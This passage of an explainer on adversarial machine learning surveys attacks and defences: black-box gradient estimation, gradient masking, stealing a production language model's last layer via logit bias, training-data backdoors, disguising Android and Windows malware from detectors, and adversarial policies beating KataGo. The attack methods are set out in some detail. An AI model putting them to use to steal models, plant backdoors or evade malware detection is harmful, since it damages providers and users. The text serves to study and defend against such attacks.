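The attacker usually starts with a real photo of a truck and blends it with the cat photo until the label is about to change, which gives a point near the decision boundary. The attacker then tries small random steps and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the cat photo without losing the label "truck". The attack succeeds once the difference from the cat photo fits within the perturbation budget. Some versions also use the labels to estimate which way the boundary slopes.

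Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used labels to estimate something like a score. They added random noise to an image many times and measured how often the model still labeled it "truck". Noise usually leaves the label unchanged when the image is far inside the truck region, but often changes it when the image is near the boundary. The method works without scores, but each estimate takes many queries.

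### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees real scores can measure how each pixel value affects them. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the class the attacker wants, and let $e_i$ be a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The method of central differences raises and lowers the $i$-th value by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

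An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the gradient with two queries per input value, or 6,144 queries for a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. An attacker with the weights can compute the whole gradient by running the model forward once and then working back from the output to the input in a single backward pass.

Attacks usually take many steps and need a new gradient at each. Over 100 steps, central differences would take 614,400 queries, while the attacker with the weights would need 100 backward passes and no queries. Larger images require more queries per gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that one full gradient for an image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 evaluations of the model.

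Their own attack estimates the slopes for a small batch of pixel values at a time instead of computing the full gradient. It changes those values and moves on to the next batch, starting with the pixels that seem to matter most. It also searches over fewer values by designing a coarse perturbation and enlarging it to the size of the image. With a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, even a full gradient takes only 6,144 queries.

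Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. Their estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for every pixel value, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the test step. A pair of queries shows how steeply the score rises or falls along one random direction. Directions with a steep rise count for more in the sum, so the sum tends to point in a direction that raises the score. The estimate is noisy, but a step in roughly the right direction still raises the score, and the next estimate can correct some of the error.

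The test of this approach used a classifier of everyday photographs. The attacker had to make it give a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model, the goal and the perturbation budget stayed the same while the output visible to the attacker changed.

| Output the attacker sees | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
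| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker could see all the scores, the median attack took about 2% of the queries that central differences would need to estimate a single gradient for the same image. When the attacker could see only labels, the attack took more than 200 times as many queries, though it still usually worked. The label-only result comes from 100 images, the other two from 1,000. All three also depend on how good the attacks were in 2018, and label-only attacks have since improved a great deal.

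### Neglected combinations of access

Suya and colleagues sorted attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the training data. This gives 24 combinations, and they found no published attack for 12 of them.

Nobody had studied attackers who have plenty of data from a different source than the target's training data, though Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case. Anyone can collect many pictures from the internet, but few outsiders can get pictures like those in a hospital's private collection.

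Suya and colleagues found only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, designed for targets that return scores for just the top few classes, though many commercial services work this way. They therefore adapted a strong attack that normally needs all the scores so that it uses only the top one. The adapted attack clearly beat the one by Ilyas and colleagues, but mostly did worse than a newer attack that uses no scores.

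The top score may still be useful to an attacker, but researchers hadn't worked out how to exploit it. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time and attacks with all the scores succeeded almost always, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

Differences in access can also make a new attack look better than it is. One paper compared its new attack, which used queries and four substitute models, with an older one, Square Attack, which used only queries. The new attack needed 1,242 queries on average, and Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four substitutes, trying a transfer attack first and using Square Attack only on the images for which the transfer failed. This combination averaged 117 queries and had a success rate of 100%, compared with 97.7% for the new attack.

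### Gradient masking

An attacker with the weights can search for inputs that fool the model on their own computer, so the operator sees no suspicious queries. But the gradients they compute from those weights may be useless, because some defences distort gradients without removing the model's mistakes. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is why a white-box test sometimes finds fewer mistakes than a black-box one.

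*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces every pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If the attacker raises the value to 0.69, the row stays the same, but at 0.71 the first zero becomes a one. The model's output therefore changes in jumps, and between jumps the gradient is zero.

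The defence's inventors combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. They tested the model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 per pixel value. Under their own white-box attack, it classified 80% of the images correctly. But adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, so its robust accuracy couldn't have been higher than that.

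Athalye and colleagues attacked the model with a better gradient. They kept the encoding's jumps in the forward pass but replaced them with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

Gradients can fail in other ways. Some defences change the input at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Others pass the input through such a long chain of computations that the gradient becomes almost zero or enormous. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a major machine learning conference in 2018 that were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

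A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is one warning sign. Athalye and colleagues list several others:

- One large step along the gradient works better than many small ones.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the attack's success.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

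A test without any of these signs may still have missed masked gradients.

### What a defender may keep secret

In computer security, testers are traditionally expected to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. The principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as a small secret, such as an encryption key, stays hidden. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning in their 2019 guide to testing defences, where they argue that nobody should rely on keeping the defence algorithm secret, even in a black-box threat model.

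They do accept some secrets, under two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A defence that draws new random numbers for each input can meet both conditions, provided the attacker is assumed to know the distribution they come from. A defence that always adds the same secret list of numbers to the model's output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows the model's original output can subtract it from the returned output to recover the secret.

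A legitimate secret doesn't make a defence secure. One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke resized each image at random and added a border of random width before classifying it. The strongest attack its inventors tried had left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues didn't know which size and border the system would pick, but they knew the possible range. Their attack averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to zero.

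Athalye and colleagues also say that a threat model should, at a minimum, let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and query the model. The weights and training data can stay secret. Some real attackers have less access, including the malware author who can't query the detector. But anyone who claims that a defence works shouldn't rely on attackers being this limited, because the next one may well be able to buy a copy of the detector.

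The weights of a commercial model may not meet Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a secret. Replacing them after a leak could mean training a new model, which is expensive. Whether an attacker can extract them depends partly on what the provider's interface returns.

### Extracting part of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary customers could recover the last layer of several OpenAI language models. The researchers had OpenAI's permission to try the attack.

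For a given prompt $p$, a language model first computes a list of numbers $g(p)$, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

The model then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of Meta's first LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

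This difference in size lets an attacker work out the size of the hidden state. Suppose a model has two numbers in its hidden state and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each prompt gives three logits, which are a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane because only two numbers vary. Similarly, an attacker with logits for enough prompts can count the independent directions in which they vary, and that count is the size of the hidden state. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the researchers measured 2,047, and the true value is 2,048. An attacker can also recover $W$ from the same data, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. The researchers proved that outputs alone can't remove this uncertainty completely.

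OpenAI's interface didn't return logits, but customers could work them out by combining two features. The interface showed the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, which OpenAI's help page describes as a number from −100 to 100 that makes a chosen token less or more likely. The researchers used the bias to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, corrected for its effect, and repeated this until they had the logits of the whole vocabulary.

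The attack recovered the last layer of two small models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, and showed that their hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. The researchers also found the size of the hidden state in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 sizes. The researchers estimated that extracting the full last layer of these two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it.

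A single layer isn't enough to compute gradients through the whole model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it. They doubt that the method can reach a second layer, because it depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication. Still, the attack recovered exact information about weights OpenAI had kept secret, using features meant for ordinary customers. In a post about the study, the researchers point out that Anthropic's models were not vulnerable, because the company's interface had never offered a logit bias.

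The team told the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after a standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of logit bias together with log probabilities. A customer reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread called *Logit_bias does not work now*, that the bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. The customer had been using the old behaviour to read the probabilities of particular tokens and asked for a workaround.

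The attack was still possible under the restriction, but it took more queries. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model switches to it. The bias needed for the switch shows how far apart the two logits were. This is a search for a decision boundary, as in the label-only attacks on image classifiers. The best reported version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log probabilities were available, and was somewhat less precise.

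Removing the logit bias would stop all of these attacks, but some customers need it to control what the model writes. The researchers suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of its uses. They warn that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the model picks its next token, might still leak the logits.

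## What the attacker can change

Even an attacker who knows everything about a model has to change an input, a training example or the model itself to make it err. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacking classifiers and other predictive models, and match them with attacks.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or alter training examples | Data poisoning, backdoors |
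| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs of the trained model | Evasion, backdoors |
| Source code control | Alter the learning algorithm or a code library it uses | Some backdoors |
| Label limit | Add training examples without choosing their labels | Clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors |
| Query access | Submit inputs and read the outputs | Black-box evasion, model extraction, many attacks on the privacy of training data, energy-latency attacks |

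The label limit restricts the attacker, who cannot choose the labels on the training data. The watch seller worked under this limit, because someone else correctly labelled his harmless message. Model control is most common in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server, and any of them can send a malicious update. Energy-latency attacks use inputs that take a model unusually long to process, so that other users have to wait.

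A backdoor usually requires control of both the training data, to plant it, and the test data, to trigger it. The toy spam filter gives the advertisement a score of 4 and blocks anything that scores zero or more. Suppose the insider adds old emails containing the made-up word "zorvex" to the training data and labels them legitimate, and the filter learns a weight of −5 for that word. Nobody else uses the word, so the filter treats other mail as before and still does well in ordinary tests. The insider then adds "zorvex" to the advertisement, its score drops to −1, and the filter delivers it.

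The insider needs to control both the training data and the advertisement. Without control of the training data, "zorvex" would have a weight of 0, so adding it to the advertisement would do nothing. The weight also wouldn't matter if he couldn't change the advertisement, because no email would contain the word.

The attacker can plant the backdoor in other ways. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker sends harmless messages that contain the trigger word and lets honest workers label them. Someone who controls the source code can build the backdoor into the training program, which is a particular risk when a developer pays another company to do the training. In both cases, the attacker still has to put the trigger into an input later.

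### Five kinds of permitted input

Control of the test data can range from changing a few pixels to submitting any input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) divides this range into five action spaces, each a set of inputs the attacker may use.

The narrowest set of allowed changes is *indistinguishable perturbation*. The attacker receives an input that someone else chose, such as a photo of a cat, and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to obey this rule.

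*Content-preserving perturbation* allows visible changes. Suppose someone is illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that compares streams with the original. The stream has to show that match, but the pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers want to watch the pirated stream, so they will accept these changes if they can still follow the fight.

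An attacker limited to *non-suspicious input* can submit anything that looks real to a person. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a camera system that checks faces against a database of people banned from an area. The guards don't know these people's faces, but they make sure everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. A banned person can wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary face.

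With *content-constrained input*, the attacker can build the input from scratch but has to include a certain payload. Spam has to advertise the product, and malware has to do its damage. A spammer who sends the advertisement as a picture can design the whole picture to confuse the filter.

Finally, *unconstrained input* can be anything. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold any object in front of it, because nobody is watching. The thief still has to make the object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately.

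The action space for the same attack can change depending on whether a person is there to notice it. Without guards, the banned group can submit any input. A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant needs to sound innocent only if somebody is there to hear it. Even then, the disguise is pointless if the assistant confirms the command out loud.

Only some of the five categories can be ranked by strength. An indistinguishable change also preserves the content, and an attacker without constraints can do whatever the others can. But a change that preserves the content can still look suspicious, as when someone films a boxing match off a television screen. An input can also avoid suspicion without preserving the content, as when a good disguise hides a face.

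### Who chooses the input and who moves first

A threat model should specify who chooses the input that the attacker perturbs. Researchers who measure robust accuracy usually start from test images that the attacker did not choose. If a classifier labels 95% of ordinary photos correctly, an attacker who can choose the photo only has to find one of the other 5% and doesn't need to change it.

The banned group has a similar advantage, since it only needs to get one member in. If the camera system misses each disguised member with probability 5%, independently of the others, a group of ten will get at least one person past the cameras with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

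An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of the resulting inputs and train a model to recognise them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can design inputs for that particular model, and the defender has no examples of them to train on. Carlini and Wagner, for example, broke many published detectors of adversarial examples with such adaptive attacks.

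Gilmer and colleagues use the established terms *reactive* for defences that adapt to current attacks and *proactive* for defences that have to anticipate them. Spam filtering is a repeated game, so a reactive filter can be useful even if spammers get around it next month. But the filter's success against last month's spam doesn't show that it would withstand a spammer who has studied it.

### From feature vectors to working malware

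A spammer who deletes "prize" from an email changes exactly one feature of the toy filter. Malware authors seldom control features so directly. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a detector computes from them. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns a program $z$ into a list $x = \varphi(z)$.

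In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the feature vector $x$ that makes the detector misclassify $x + \delta$. To infect a phone, the attacker still needs a real program with those features, and there is generally no way to invert the feature map $\varphi$ to get one.

This is less of a problem with images, because an attacker with access to the file can set each pixel value separately. In software, features come in bundles. The Android malware detector DREBIN records whether an app contains certain permissions, web addresses and other components, and computes a weighted sum, much like the toy filter. An attacker who wants to add one harmless-looking component may also have to add the code that it depends on, and this code can switch on other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$. If $T$ is the attacker's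 sequence of changes to the program, the detector receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose the component lowers the malware score by 3, but the code it needs raises the score by 2, for a net reduction of only 1. Other code might lower the score further, but the attacker usually can't calculate these side effects exactly in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints that any problem-space attack must specify. They also built an attack on Android malware detectors that was meant to satisfy all four.

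| Constraint | What it requires | How the Android attack meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | It only adds code, which comes from harmless apps |
| Preserved function | The program still does what the attacker wants | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the program takes it for a real one | Nearly all the added code comes from real apps |
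| Resistance to preprocessing | Automatic clean-up doesn't undo the change | The attack hides from code analysis that the added code never runs |

Earlier attacks often neglected at least one of these. Grosse and colleagues, for example, only added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists the app's permissions and components. The malware kept working, but a defender could undo the change by detecting permissions that the app never uses.

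The attacker in the Android study had full knowledge of the detector. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the researchers disguised all the malware in their experiments, taking a few minutes per app on average. They also evaded a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to alter more features. They installed and ran the altered apps on a phone emulator to check only for serious damage, since this test couldn't exercise every function of an app.

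A perturbation budget ε can't replace the four constraints. The ε-ball around $x$ is the set of all lists within distance ε of it, and many of these lists don't belong to any working program. A permission is either present (1) or absent (0), but if ε is 0.1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the ball contains lists in which a permission has the value 0.1. Other features depend on each other. Some detectors record how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a file, as shares that must add up to 1. With an ε of 0.01, the attacker could raise every share by 0.01, but the total would then be 3.56, which is impossible for a real file. Other lists in the ball may belong to real programs that have lost a function the malware needs.

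The ball also leaves out some working programs. An attacker can add a lot of unused code without affecting what the malware does, and this may change many features by large amounts.

Feature-space tests are still useful if they cover the right set of changes. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack succeeds under the limits that the real constraints impose. A detector that withstands every feature change a real program could produce is therefore safe from problem-space attacks. Robustness within an ε-ball doesn't guarantee this, because the ball may leave out some of those changes.

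Conversely, a successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one, provided the attacker can make every permitted feature change through a valid change to the object. This condition roughly holds for image files but rarely for software.

### A malware study with both limits

In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) use a threat model in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and the defence, but must keep the norm of the perturbation within ε and keep the malware working. They say they choose ε "to preserve malware functionality".

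It's hard to see how any useful limit ε on the size of a change could ensure that a program still works. One wrong byte can stop it from running, while a large block of unused data added to the end of the file may do no harm.

The main experiments tested the norm limit. The detector was a neural network that read 2,381 features of each Windows program from EMBER, a public dataset. The attacks changed the values of these features, typically with ε between 0.1 and 0.5. The average attack success rate was 72.3% without the defence and 34.4% with it. Only one of the five main attacks was designed to respect the Windows file format. The improvement may be real, but it was measured mostly on altered feature vectors, and the study doesn't establish how many of them correspond to working malware.

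A separate test used attacks that were supposed to keep the programs working. The researchers checked each file's structure, sections, table of imported functions, and how random its bytes looked. Of the files, 92.4% passed. The attack success rate was 29.3%, and the reported "overall success" was 24.9%. These checks can show that a file is well formed, but not that it does anything harmful when someone opens it.

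The study also reports that 27.0% of attacks both succeeded and preserved function. That is almost exactly 29.3% multiplied by 92.4%, so the figure seems to come from the file checks and not from running the malware. Multiplying by 92.4% again gives the overall success rate of 24.9%, which suggests the study counted the failed checks twice. If so, 27% is the better estimate of how many attacks fooled the detector with a well-formed file.

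### Beating a Go program with legal moves

Some attackers can change only their own actions and don't perturb anything. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacker was another program that could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They call such an attacker an adversarial policy, since a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

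Lan and colleagues (2022) gave their attacker more power than Wang and colleagues did, letting it add two stones to a position to make KataGo play badly. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can force KataGo to make a particular move has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

In one study of attacks on the Go program KataGo, the attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its weights or compute gradients. The attacker trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from its own side of the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

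KataGo normally looks ahead too. This search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU days on Nvidia V100s (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

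They trained a second adversary against this defended version, which took 2,223 GPU days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is often above 99% until just before the capture. The attack also works against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, where it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

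The adversary beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. An adversary with enough training might instead win by becoming a better Go player than KataGo, which is one reason the researchers report training compute.

People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

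### Later defences of KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, and it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

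Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own method, with more training and more positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's network type caused its vulnerability. They trained new adversaries against all three.

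| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
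| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing back. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

More search helped the defended programs by very different amounts. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the table, which used less than 5% of its target's training compute, became nearly harmless when the target used 4,096 visits. But the final adversary from the nine rounds, which used 26% of its target's training compute, still won often at 65,536 visits. Testing only the adversary trained with less compute would have made the defence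 look much better than it was.

Tseng and colleagues had no ε to limit the attacker, so they needed other definitions of robustness. They asked whether KataGo avoids game-losing mistakes that a human wouldn't make, how much computing power an attacker needs to train a winning adversary, and whether KataGo can overcome a weakness by searching longer. The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, but none of the defended programs was as robust as a human player.

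KataGo could learn to beat any fixed adversary with fairly little computing power. After nine rounds of training, it lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already met, provided it used some search. But the attacker could always train a new adversary against the latest fixed version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computing power, since training the adversaries over the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defender. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while someone is trying to exploit it, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

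## Limits on the size of a perturbation

The rules of Go limit what an attacker can do, but an attacker with access to an image file can set every pixel value. Most studies of image classifiers therefore set a perturbation budget ε, and the changes allowed within it depend on how the researchers measure the distance between the original and altered images.

### Four norms

Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to an input, with one entry for each input value. A norm measures the size of $\delta$ as a single number. The last column of the table below gives the size of the change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) under the four norms that researchers use most.

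| Norm | In words | In symbols | Size of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | How many values change | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | 2 |
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of the changes, ignoring signs | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | Straight-line distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest single change | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.4 |

Strictly speaking, $\ell_0$ isn't a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but researchers call it one anyway.

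An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every value a little, while an $\ell_0$ budget lets them change a few values as much as they like. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues suggest $\ell_0$ for inputs made of zeros and ones, such as the list of permissions in an app. Any change to such a feature has size 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget below 1 allows no changes at all, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker change every feature.

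### Two budgets for one small image

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for these images is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each one by up to 8. The usual $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5.

If an attacker moves every value by the full 8/255, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is

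$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} = \sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

Changing every value by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget produces a perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Under the $\ell_2$ budget, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.009. An attacker who changes only one value can move it by 0.5, about 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other rules out, so a defence that withstands attacks under one may still fail under the other.

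### The same budgets against a linear classifier

The damage each budget allows depends on the model. For example, a linear classifier might have the score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with 3,072 weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, no term in this sum can exceed $\lvert w_i\rvert\,\varepsilon$. The attacker reaches that limit for every term at once by raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The largest possible change is therefore

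$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1 = \frac{8}{255}\times 3072\times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

Under the $\ell_2$ budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $w\cdot\delta$ can't exceed $\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The attacker reaches this limit by making each change proportional to its weight:

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_2 = 0.5\times\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01 \approx 0.28$$

Suppose the classifier gives an image the score 0.5 and answers "cat" for any score above zero. The first attacker can push the score down to −0.46 and change the answer. The second can only get it down to 0.22. (Both calculations assume that no pixel value runs into 0 or 1 on the way.)

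Suppose a second classifier has one weight of 0.554 and all its other weights are zero. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is the same as before, so the $\ell_2$ attacker can still change the score by 0.28. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change the one input value with a nonzero weight by only 0.031, which changes the score by 0.017. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is therefore more dangerous than the $\ell_2$ budget for the first classifier but less dangerous for the second.

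### Two measures of robustness

Carlini and colleagues give two common ways to define how robust a model $f$ is. One fixes the budget and asks how badly the model can do within it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input with the correct label $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is. For each original input, the formula takes the altered input $x'$ within the budget that has the highest loss, then averages these losses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of inputs on which an attacker can succeed, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

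The other measure sets no budget and asks how far the attacker has to go:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\Big]$$

$A_{x,y}$ is the set of inputs that count as a success for the attacker, such as all those the model misclassifies. Some researchers use the median distance instead of the mean.

The mean smallest successful perturbation and accuracy at a fixed budget can rank two models differently. Suppose the smallest successful $\ell_\infty$ changes for three images are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09 on model A, and 0.035 for all three on model B. Model A has the larger mean, 0.04 against 0.035. But at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), model B classifies all three images correctly under attack, while model A classifies only one correctly.

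Except for very small models, nobody can compute the smallest successful distance or the robust accuracy exactly. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05 proves that the smallest successful distance is at most 0.05, but a better attack might find one at 0.02. Attacks therefore tend to make a model look more robust than it is. A mathematical proof gives a figure that tends to be too low instead, but researchers usually have to design the network for the proof, which reduces its accuracy. One such model on RobustBench, a ranking of defended image classifiers, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy measured with attacks is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. Even without an attack, the model classifies only 44.73% of images correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs usually cover only the specific images tested.

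### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to look for the worst input within a budget. It takes small steps that raise the model's loss and returns to the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, an attacker with the weights proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image $x$ or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value.
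3. Move each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest image that the budget allows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop when the model errs or further steps no longer help.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. Using only the sign of the gradient gives the same move that worked best against the linear classifier. A neural network isn't linear, so the gradient changes along the way and the attacker has to compute it again after each step.

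The $\ell_\infty$ projection treats each value separately. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value reaches 0.531 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, and the projection puts it back at 0.531. The projection also keeps every value between 0 and 1, so a value that starts at 0.99 can't rise above 1.

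For an $\ell_2$ budget, the projection scales down the whole perturbation. If the perturbation's norm is 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, the attacker multiplies every change by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. For an $\ell_1$ budget, the projection reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero. With a budget of 0.6, changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Because the smallest changes become zero, $\ell_1$ attacks tend to alter few values.

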